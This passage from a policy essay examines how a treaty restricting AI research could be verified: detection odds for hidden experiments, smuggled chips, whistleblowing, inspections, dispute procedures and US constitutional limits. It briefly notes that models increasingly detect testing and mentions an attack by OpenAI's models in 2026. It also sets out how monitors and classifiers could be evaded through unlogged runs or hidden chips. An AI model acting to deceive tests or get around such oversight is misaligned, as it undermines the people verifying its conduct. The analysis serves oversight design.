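Eight chips are 0.008% of the 100,000-chip site, and the experiment uses about 700 chip-hours. The 100,000 unexplained chip-hours in the example would cover more than 140 such experiments. Even the 6% error that Dean and Larsen hope for in compute accounts would leave room for over 1,400 a week, if it means 6% of all chip-hours. The electricity meter would not reveal the experiment either, because the site draws roughly 140 megawatts and a good industrial meter is accurate to about 0.2%. That margin is 280 kilowatts, enough to power 200 chips.

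Random spot checks would work better against repeated cheating. Suppose inspectors pick 1,000 chips a day and check that each is running a program listed in the signed ledger. The chance that one day's check includes at least one of the eight chips is:

1 − (1 − 0.00008)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.077, or about 8%

A single 3.6-day experiment would escape detection about three times in four. But if the team ran 20 one after another, the chance that all 20 escaped detection would be about 0.3%. A research programme usually needs many experiments, so even a modest rate of checking could make unlogged work at a declared site very risky.

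If a team logs a banned experiment as maintenance, the chip-hours and electricity use still match the ledger, and only someone who reads the code can notice the false description. None of these checks covers a computer that the inspectors don't know about.

### How little hardware a new idea has needed

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much computing power it took to develop 36 pretraining improvements used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the computation in the original paper's experiments and noted the hardware. Scher's point that about half of them needed less than eight H100s comes from this analysis. A cap on total computation, set at the amount used to train the 2019 model GPT-2, would also have allowed about half of them.

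Some of the most important ideas in the field needed little computation. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine, which eight H100s could now do in about three and a half hours. Nine of the 36 ideas needed almost no computation because they are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic and could be tested without training a whole model. Some of these nine still needed many chips for a short time. ZeRO, a method for splitting a model's memory needs among chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

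These figures are a problem for a research restriction, because MIRI's draft would allow 16 unmonitored H100s and eight would have been enough for half of Barnett's list.

Barnett's figures may understate the computing needed for a discovery, because they cover only the experiments that researchers published. They leave out failed ideas, later work to confirm that a method holds up at scale, the secret methods of closed companies and everything that happens after pretraining. But the figures may also be too high, because the researchers had plenty of chips and little reason to use them sparingly. Under a cap, Barnett expects them to run smaller tests, stop the unpromising ones sooner and look for different kinds of improvement.

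Algorithmic innovations have also come to require more computation. Excluding those that needed almost none, the total computation per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold. If both trends continued until 2028, a typical innovation would take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Eight H100s would need almost ten years to do that much computation. Barnett thinks caps near those levels might slow algorithmic progress. But researchers may have used more chips because they had more, in which case the trend is weak evidence of what a determined small group would need.

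### Why scale still matters

Finding a method and getting its full benefit can take very different amounts of hardware. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They retrained small models with and without the period's best-known improvements, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the improvements they tested gave the same modest benefit at every model size.

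Two changes behaved differently. One was the move to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory. In small experiments, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a Transformer to reach a low standard of prediction and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. When Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the scale of 2023 models, about 10²² FLOP, the advantage grew to 352 times. The other change was a better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more training text, worth a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 scale. Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct a total gain of 3,360 times, and on a logarithmic scale these two changes make up most of it:

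ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360) = 0.88, or 88%

The total gain over the same years may have been only 20-fold for someone training with 10¹⁶ FLOP. A secret group with little hardware would therefore gain much less from the same discoveries than a frontier laboratory.

The 88% figure is an extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards, and it depends heavily on how well the LSTMs were tuned. It also leaves out better data and the reinforcement learning behind recent reasoning models.

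Both studies cover the Transformer. It gained more from scale than any other change that Gundlach and colleagues examined, yet by Barnett's count its inventors needed only one machine. Its advantage was already large in small models, so a secret group could have discovered it. By contrast, the old and new rules for dividing computation give similar results in small models and diverge as models grow. Researchers had adopted the wrong rule partly because of small experiments, so a group with eight chips would probably have missed the error.

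A secret group could test many ideas with little risk of detection. But to find out which of them work in a large model, and then to build that model, it would need hardware that is much easier to detect. If it used a monitored cluster, a review of large training runs could catch the new method. Otherwise it would need a large secret data centre of its own.

An agreement could itself weaken this pattern. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation for the finding by Gundlach and colleagues, that developers found algorithms suited to large scale because they were scaling up and looked for them. A group limited to a few hundred chips would look for methods that work well at that scale. Nobody knows how many exist, because well-funded researchers have had little reason to search for them.

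### How many chips could stay hidden

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem in verifying a research restriction. The AI Futures Project is fairly optimistic about finding them. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, reports in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group estimates the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips. Most chips are in data centres that use as much electricity as power plants produce, so they are hard to hide. Inspectors would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia, which designs the chips, and TSMC, which makes them. Auditors in the factories would track new chips.

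In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario that sets out Plan A, the world has computing power equivalent to about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029, so the remaining 1.5% would be equivalent to 3 million. One branch of the scenario follows a secret Chinese project with the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s. If the project used them all together at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, it would reach the training cap in MIRI's draft, 10²⁴ FLOP, in less than an hour and a half.

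The group argues that this is still too little to win a race. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a defence of the proposal, estimates that a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power the leading laboratories had before the deal, even if the cheating government had prepared well. Alexander says such a project would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. A reader of *AI 2040* asked why it would take over ten years to do what an open race would have done in about one, especially when Plan A makes nearly all algorithms public. The group replied that progress depends mainly on computing power.

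That reply holds only if algorithms cannot make up for missing chips. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that under the plan, companies publish new algorithms before regulators decide which are too dangerous to use. A government that broke the agreement could start using the forbidden ones almost immediately.

Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that each side must still trust the other's first declaration of its computing power. Smuggling shows how uncertain that figure could be. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025, in violation of US export controls. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of all the computing power in China, and more than the secret project has in the scenario.

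Investigators can trace some of this trade. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that studies illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips sent through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy only about 430 H100s at 2025 prices. Customer records identify the first buyer, but after a few resales they may not help investigators locate the chip.

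But smuggled chips are not necessarily hidden from the Chinese government. If it wanted to comply, it could probably find most of them, and many may already be in large data centres that inspectors would visit. The smuggling figures are therefore a stronger objection to the 98.5% figure when one government is checking an unwilling rival than when two willing governments are searching together.

Ordinary computers are a smaller worry. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful decentralised training run reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, even with AI chips. It cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could organise in secret. Better methods for decentralised training would reduce that share.

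A hidden project may also shrink over time if it cannot buy replacement chips. One commenter on *AI 2040* believes that most chips fail after about five years of use. The same commenter puts the chance that spies would discover a secret project at over 70%. That number is a guess, but there is at least one long historical case that tested how well a government can keep such a secret.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

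The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and was one of the three governments chosen to hold the treaty's official documents. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially developed vaccines and other medical products. Many of the institutes secretly worked on weapons, including strains of plague and anthrax that resisted antibiotics. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said it had employed more than 30,000 people at its height.

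Western governments had clues but no proof. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a weapons accident, but some respected American scientists found the Soviet explanation believable. Independent researchers settled the question only after the Soviet Union collapsed, when they mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

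In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a business trip to Paris. He was the first senior scientist to defect from the programme, and he described a much larger effort than British and American officials had believed existed. Their governments put pressure on the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 British and American experts visited four sites. Their hosts limited what they could see. At one institute, technical staff said they had done research on smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. Alibek left for the United States in 1992, and that year Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had continued in violation of the treaty.

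The case shows that a government can employ thousands of scientists on banned research for about 15 years before one of them gives a full account to the other side. It does not show that inspections fail, because the convention had no inspectors. Even a leak that killed dozens of people did not settle whether the government was breaking the ban, and an AI experiment leaves no evidence as visible as that.

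Soviet citizens who wanted to report the programme had almost no safe way to do it, and Pasechnik could speak only because his employers had let him travel. Scher suggests that an agreement include anonymous reporting channels, asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and large rewards. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

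Leaders can also order their own staff to report violations. In 1973 James Schlesinger, then director of the CIA, told all employees to report any activity that might fall outside the agency's legal charter. The replies filled nearly 700 pages. An order like this would help against a secret project that some officials had started on their own, but would do little if the leader had approved the project.

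### When agents replace the people who might talk

Whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret. Suppose each person who understands a project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting it in any year, and that they decide independently. For a project with n such people:

chance of a report within a year = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

With 1,000 people, the chance is 63%. With 20 people, it is 2%, and even over ten years it reaches only 18%.

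The Soviet case suggests that 1 in 1,000 may be far too hopeful for a police state. If only a tenth of Biopreparat's 30,000 employees understood its purpose, the first senior defector came after about 45,000 person-years of informed work. At that rate, a project with 1,000 informed people would have about a 2% chance of exposure each year, and one with 20 would have a 0.04% chance. One case is a poor basis for estimating a rate, and rewards and asylum might raise the rate a great deal, but no plausible reward would make up for a project having so few people who could expose it.

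Automation could let a secret project run with very few people. Scher notes that most AI research today needs both experts and chips, but will need only chips once AI systems can do the research themselves. For now, people direct the work, so a secret project would have to recruit scarce specialists. Rival intelligence services could notice if those specialists stopped appearing at conferences or moved to an unfamiliar employer. If AI agents also directed the work, a project might need only some technicians, a few managers and the officials who approved it.

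The agents would need chips to run on as well as chips for their experiments, so with automation, enforcing a ban would depend more on finding hardware. Scher proposes using classifiers to check all inference on monitored chips for signs of restricted research, so that a secret project could not use a legal model for its research. But inference takes relatively few chips, so the project could run a model on hidden chips, which the classifiers would not cover. A government whose own companies build frontier models could probably get a copy of one easily.

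An agreement signed before AI systems could automate research would therefore be much easier to verify than one signed afterwards. Scher suggests trying to prevent the development of such systems, for instance by limiting how much code is in their training data. It may be too late for this at the leading laboratories, which already train their models heavily on code. Limiting who can obtain these models is still possible, though Scher doubts that company security could stop a well-resourced government from obtaining them.

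### Interviews, searches and intelligence

Verification bodies can seek out witnesses instead of waiting for volunteers. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors may interview a facility's staff, and an AI agreement could give its inspectors the same right. Interviewing staff separately is useful because they would find it hard to keep a false story consistent, as the smallpox episode shows. Scher suggests that the researcher's home country might oversee the interview to guard against mistreatment, but this could also frighten a witness who has something to say about that country's government.

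Lie detectors would add little at present. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for their staff, but scientists have not established that the tests work for screening. At most, a bad result could justify further investigation. The AI Futures Project expects much better technology. In its scenario, lie detectors and improved monitoring make both governments very confident by 2040 that no secret project exists. A member of the team estimates a roughly two-thirds chance that AI systems at the level of top human experts would invent such lie detectors, so a careful government should not count on them.

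Searches have a stronger legal precedent. A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member country, which has no right to refuse. No country has ever used this power, perhaps because a search that finds nothing embarrasses the government that asked for it. For AI, Scher suggests warrants approved by an international judge whom the host country has accepted. Researchers tend to write down their ideas and results, so a successful search could uncover detailed records.

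Inspectors still need to know where to search. An eight-chip H100 server is about the size of a large suitcase and can stand in any room with enough power and cooling, so inspectors could search a whole university and miss it. Someone can also erase files in minutes, whereas cleaning a weapons plant takes weeks. Short-notice searches are therefore much better suited to a suspected data centre, because nobody can remove its chips and power lines overnight.

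Intelligence agencies would have to tell inspectors where to look for most hidden research. They can look for unusual chip purchases, rentals and hiring, intercept communications, and recruit people with access. They could also read the scientific literature, as the IAEA does for signs of undeclared nuclear work. Scher thinks this might catch researchers who break the rules out of conviction, because they may want to publish. A stop in publication can also be a sign of secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and concluded that their governments were working on a bomb. A ban on publishing AI research would remove this sign, because everyone would stop publishing.

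*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that human sources will matter more because AI will make technical spying cheap, spread false information widely, and perhaps weaken the security of electronic communications. It also warns that security services may use AI to predict where foreign officers will meet their agents. Governments monitoring an AI agreement could then depend more on human sources at a time when secret projects employ fewer people who could be recruited.

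### Capability gains that nobody can explain

Inspectors could also look for signs of unrecorded research in an organisation's models. If an agreement holds training compute fixed and bans better algorithms, new models should perform no better than earlier ones. Outside testers could give every new model the same tests and ask the organisation to explain any rise in scores.

This method needs no access to code, which could make it acceptable to governments that refuse closer inspection. But Scher points out that nobody can yet accurately predict a model's capabilities from the computing power, data and algorithms behind it. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested. METR could only roughly estimate the speed-up at Anthropic, even with the company's cooperation, so testers with less access could easily miss a modest secret improvement or see one that wasn't there. A large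 jump would be stronger evidence, but the developer might have found better data, which the agreement may or may not forbid, and the testers could still only recommend an investigation.

The tests also require access to the model. They could expose a company that used banned research to improve a product, because the company has to release the product to profit from it. But a government seeking a military advantage could keep its model at the secret site and never let outsiders use it.

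## Acting on a finding and limiting the harm of review

A flag from an AI reviewer is only a reason to investigate, since most flags may be false alarms. The same is true of an unexplained jump in a model's test scores. An agreement therefore needs a procedure for getting from a flag to a decision. It also needs limits on that procedure, because people who can read a laboratory's research can misuse what they learn.

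### From a flag to a remedy

Suppose the verification body has let the invented laboratory use change 4,812, the 38 lines that skip easy training examples, only for its small medical model. Five months later, the AI reviewer flags a run that trained a general language model on 2,000 chips with the change switched on.

The verification body first asks for an explanation. The laboratory has ten days to say who started the run and why, and must preserve the records in the meantime. For example, an engineer may have copied a settings file from the medical project by mistake. If the logs support that explanation, the case can close once the laboratory corrects the file.

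If they don't, human experts examine the run at the laboratory, under a duty of confidentiality. They read the flagged code, the logs and the agents' transcripts, and interview the engineer. Their report covers only facts, such as that the setting was on for 19 days and that a manager asked for a comparison with the company's main model. A separate panel hears the laboratory and its government, then rules on whether the laboratory broke the agreement. Either side can appeal to people who took no part in the ruling, but the run stays paused until they decide.

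Each stage needs its own standard of proof, because mistakes become more costly as the case proceeds. Let p be the probability that a violation occurred, W the harm of acting wrongly against an innocent party, and M the harm of failing to act on a real violation. Acting is the better choice when:

p > W / (W + M)

An unnecessary question wastes a few hours. If ignoring a real violation would be 50 times as harmful as that, officials should ask whenever the probability of a violation is above 1/51, or about 2%. Even a flag from a reviewer that is right only 1 time in 22 would justify a question. But if wrongly declaring a government in breach would do nine times as much harm as missing a violation, the panel should be at least 90% sure before declaring one. Governments will not agree on exact values for these harms, so an agreement would probably express the standards in words.

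| Stage | Suitable standard of proof | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Request for explanation | A specific reason for doubt | The verification body's staff |
| Human examination | Reasonable suspicion that remains after the reply | The staff, without needing a government to make an accusation |
| Order to stop or correct work | More likely than not | A panel that includes members from third countries |
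| Finding that a government broke the agreement | Clear and convincing evidence | The same panel, with a larger majority |
| Appeal | A serious error in the ruling, or important new evidence | Different panel members |

The remedy should depend on who was responsible. If a company acted alone, its government could stop the run, delete the model and fine the company. If the government ordered the work or refused to stop it, the other parties could suspend its rights or stop observing some of their own limits. No remedy can make engineers forget a method. The verification body could let everyone use it, which would remove the violator's advantage but also spread the banned method.

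### Questions and inspections under the chemical weapons treaty

The ten-day limit comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*. A member with doubts about another can question it directly or through the treaty's Executive Council, which has 41 member countries. If the answer is inadequate, the Council can ask experts to examine the available information. If the doubts are not resolved within 60 days, the country that asked can request a special session of all members.

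In October 2021, 45 countries used the direct procedure to ask Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Russia replied in two days, within the deadline, and sent its own request to Britain, Germany, France and Sweden. According to a joint statement published by Germany's Permanent Representation to the OPCW (the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the treaty), Russia did not answer the simple questions put to it. The 45 countries repeated them in November, and the Carnegie Endowment (2021) describes the exchange as tit for tat. An AI agreement could reduce the risk of replies that don't answer the question by having the verification body ask for named records, and by starting the human examination automatically if the laboratory doesn't supply them.

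The treaty's stronger power is the challenge inspection, a short-notice search that one member can demand of another. The inspected country gets as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives at its border. The Council can stop the inspection only if, within 12 hours of receiving the request, three-quarters of its members find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The two countries involved cannot vote. Inspections therefore go ahead by default, even if a few Council members side with the suspected country.

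The inspected country must provide access, but it may protect secrets unrelated to the treaty and propose other ways to prove its compliance. The inspectors report what they found and how well the country cooperated. The Council then considers whether anyone broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused the procedure. If the accuser did abuse it, they may have to pay some of the costs.

OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that, as of July 2025, members had never requested a challenge inspection and had instead asked for specially arranged missions in Syria, Britain and elsewhere. The United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites in April 2018 after a chemical attack in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection.

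Fear of embarrassment is one explanation for this reluctance. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) gives another, which is that countries do not invoke the procedure when the suspect has a powerful protector. An unused power may still deter cheating, but countries also neglect it. By May 2025, 51 of the treaty's 193 members had not named the entry points that inspectors would use, and 107 had given no information about radio frequencies.

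Andersson Sundén and colleagues want unusual computing activity to trigger AI inspections automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. This would avoid a weakness of the chemical weapons treaty. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) reminded members that the organisation's staff cannot start an investigation themselves. A similar rule for AI would waste much of the value of an AI reviewer, which will often detect a problem before any government does. But because of false alarms, only unexplained flags should trigger an inspection.

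Syria's case also shows how long such a system can take to impose a penalty. In April 2020, OPCW investigators reported on three attacks in March 2017. They found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Syrian air force had used sarin in two of them and chlorine in the third, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group. The Executive Council acted on the report that July, and the members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports that the members restored those rights in July 2026, after a change of government. In the four years between the attacks and the suspension, an AI laboratory could train several generations of models. An AI agreement would therefore need a power to pause disputed work within days, on weaker evidence than a final ruling requires.

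### Who decides when the parties are rivals

Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues' *Who Watches?* (2026) sorts 99 verification arrangements in arms-control agreements from 1959 to 2015 by who does the inspecting. In agreements between two parties, the parties inspected each other under 58 of 61 arrangements. In agreements with more members, about half of the arrangements used an international institution. Institutions handled 9 of the 13 arrangements for checking a challenged claim, but only 21% of all arrangements.

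Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who used the same database, say a neutral institution's findings are harder to dismiss as political. That is a plausible reason to prefer a neutral institution for accusations, but 13 arrangements is a small sample, and the counts show what negotiators agreed to, not whether it worked.

An agreement between the United States and China alone would have more precedent for mutual inspection. Under a 1987 missile treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspectors from both countries could jointly collect the facts about a disputed AI run, but if they also ruled on it, they would probably split along national lines. Panel members from third countries could break the tie.

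Neither government would accept every ruling against it, and no panel could force it to. A ruling would still help the other government decide whether to stay in the agreement and, if it left, persuade third countries that it had good reason to. It would also let a government correct a violation it had honestly missed without admitting bad faith.

An AI verification body would need money that a powerful member could not withhold. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid. The verification body could ask for several years' contributions in advance, or charge the laboratories it inspects.

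### Harms from the review itself

Scher warns that bad actors could misuse verification for political repression, suppression of legitimate research and excessive surveillance, and that it could leak sensitive information. Well-meaning officials could also do harm by applying the rules badly. Scher considers whistleblower channels fairly safe in this respect, but says some other methods would need extremely careful implementation.

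Trade secrets are most at risk when people examine a disputed case, because an expert who has read the code may later work for a competitor. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior frontier AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A verification body could pay its experts much more than inspectors earn and bar them from joining competitors for a few years. It could also let laboratories hide material unrelated to the case, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for inspected sites.

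Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is fairly hopeful that secrecy concerns can be managed, because the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. The comparison helps less with algorithms, because a rival who reads an algorithm may be able to use it, but can't obtain a missile just by knowing where its base is.

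Surveillance would affect many more people than leaks. The records under review include researchers' messages, half-formed ideas and conversations with AI agents. Scher's main safeguard is automated reading, which would limit how much of this people see. The agreement could also forbid inspectors from collecting personal messages and require them to delete cleared material by a fixed date. But automation also removes a practical limit on surveillance, because an AI reviewer could read everything that thousands of researchers write, which human inspectors could never do. A government could later change the reviewer's instructions so that it looks for something else.

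That possibility makes political abuse the most serious of these harms. A government could use the review to identify scientists who criticise it, or accuse an opponent's company of banned research that outsiders are not allowed to see. Scher suggests having an international judge approve searches. An agreement could also require a permanent log of every instruction given to the reviewer, give accused researchers a lawyer who may see the evidence, and bar prosecutors from using the records for unrelated charges. These protections would work best in countries with independent courts. A police state could ignore them, though it could probably spy on its researchers even without a treaty.

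Even a system run honestly could lead people to abandon permitted work. A small laboratory might drop a useful project because it cannot afford lawyers or wait an extra month. Lists of permitted work would help, as would advance rulings, especially if a request counted as approved when officials missed a deadline. Researchers who promptly reported an accidental discovery should face no penalty. The verification body could also publish how many projects it delayed and how many of those it later cleared, so that governments could see some of the harm caused by review.

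Whoever writes the definitions could gain an advantage from them. A country with plenty of chips would lose little from a ban on more efficient training methods, while a rival short of chips might depend on them. *Article VIII* of MIRI's draft gives every party a representative in the division that interprets and revises the categories, but a majority could still target one country's strengths. Major changes could require the consent of both leading AI powers, but either could then block a necessary update. A compromise would be to let urgent changes take effect at once and expire after a few months unless both powers agreed to keep them.

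### What US law would allow

Under American law, much would depend on which activity the government restricted. It could forbid the engineer behind change 4,812 to describe the method in a lecture, forbid the laboratory to run it on 2,000 chips, or require the laboratory to keep a record of the run. The main legal analysis is *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025). Mark did most of the work as a fellow outside MIRI, under Scher's supervision. MIRI's page for the paper, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), describes it as a starting point because the subject is outside the team's expertise.

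**Banning publication** would face the strongest constitutional objections. Courts applying the First Amendment's protection of free speech are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are orders that forbid publication in advance. Mark and Scher conclude that enforcing secrecy for AI research would be a classic prior restraint. Under a test from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, the government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the country or its people.

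The closest precedent is nuclear secrecy. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about the design of nuclear weapons is "born secret", or classified from the moment someone creates it, even if that person never worked for the government. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article, based on unclassified sources and interviews, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. In *United States v. The Progressive*, a federal judge blocked publication, reasoning that such information could endanger life itself. The government dropped the case months later, after a newspaper published a letter containing much of the same information, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

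A similar rule for AI would be harder to defend. The hydrogen bomb's destructive power was well known by 1979, whereas Mark and Scher note that AI had not yet been shown capable of comparable destruction. The attack by OpenAI's models in July 2026 gives the government more evidence, but it was far less destructive than a hydrogen bomb. *Article VIII*'s ban on publishing or even teaching banned research is therefore probably the part of the draft most likely to fail in an American court. If it did, the United States could be in breach of a treaty that its constitution prevented it from enforcing.

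For decades the US government treated encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in the 1990s because officials said he needed a licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. A district court ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. An appeals panel largely agreed in 1999, but the appeals court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court made a final ruling.

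In 2000 another appeals court ruled in the case of Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online for a course. It held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that courts should also consider what the code can do. The government kept other powers, such as secrecy orders. According to the notes to *Article VIII*, it has placed hundreds of these orders on patents related to cryptography.

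**Banning experiments** would be easier to defend in court than banning the writing of code, because running a program on thousands of chips looks more like conduct than speech. Mark and Scher cite rulings that upheld limits on software because of what it does, including export controls on nuclear simulation software and restrictions on files for making untraceable guns. When a rule does not target a message, the government usually has to show only that the rule substantially serves an important interest. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, which people read and discuss, but not a model's weights. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* also argues that many safety rules could survive a First Amendment challenge.

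It is not settled whether freedom of speech includes a right to use computing power, the subject of Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?* A judge might also see a ban on experiments with certain ideas as a ban on the ideas. Mark and Scher say that if the government required approval in advance and a court treated the work as speech, the scheme would need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government would have to justify each refusal.

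**Requiring records** restricts neither speech nor experiments, and governments already require them from banks, drug companies and many others. Companies could object that a duty to describe their research forces them to speak. a16z's *AI and the First Amendment*, a discussion among appellate lawyers hosted by a venture capital firm, considers when disclosure laws compel speech in this way. A requirement to log runs and chip-hours would be easier to defend than a requirement to write about a model's dangers.

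The Fourth Amendment's limits on searches may also restrict inspection of the records. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that Los Angeles had to give hotels a chance to contest a demand for guest records before punishing them for refusing. The US law that carries out the chemical weapons treaty requires a warrant when a site's owner does not consent to a challenge inspection. It also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, although the treaty gives countries no right to refuse. A similar exception in an AI agreement could exempt the laboratories that a rival most wanted to check.

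### Whether the cure is worse

Some opponents would reject any such regime, whatever its safeguards. *Freedom First*, from the libertarian group The Advocates, objects to requiring developers to get permission before releasing their work to the public. It argues that pre-approval replaces accountability to the market with the judgment of bureaucrats and treats innovation as suspect until proven otherwise. The group would rather punish actual harms under existing laws against fraud, discrimination and defamation. TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* opposes government control of model outputs, arguing that people have a right to receive information and judge it for themselves.

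Both groups are writing about AI regulation in general, but their argument is stronger for research review. Review would intrude from the first day, mainly on people who had done nothing wrong, while the catastrophe it is meant to prevent may never come. A government determined to cheat could still work at a secret site. On this view, the world would get a permanent system for reading scientists' work that provides only partial protection.

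Supporters can reply that punishing harm afterwards doesn't help if the harm is irreversible, and that a narrow rule would leave most scientists alone. If the AI reviewer read only the code for very large training runs, it would never check a university group with a few chips. Even at a frontier laboratory, human inspectors would see only the cases that the company could not explain. This answers much of the objection about intrusion, but not the fear that governments would later widen the rule.

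Baker finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, and recommends starting AI verification with a limited system that governments can expand quickly. Supporters see a limited start as a way to learn from small mistakes, but opponents can take the nuclear history as confirmation that a narrow system will not stay narrow. An expiry date would give opponents some protection, since governments would have to justify renewing the review every few years using its record of violations found, projects delayed and secrets leaked.
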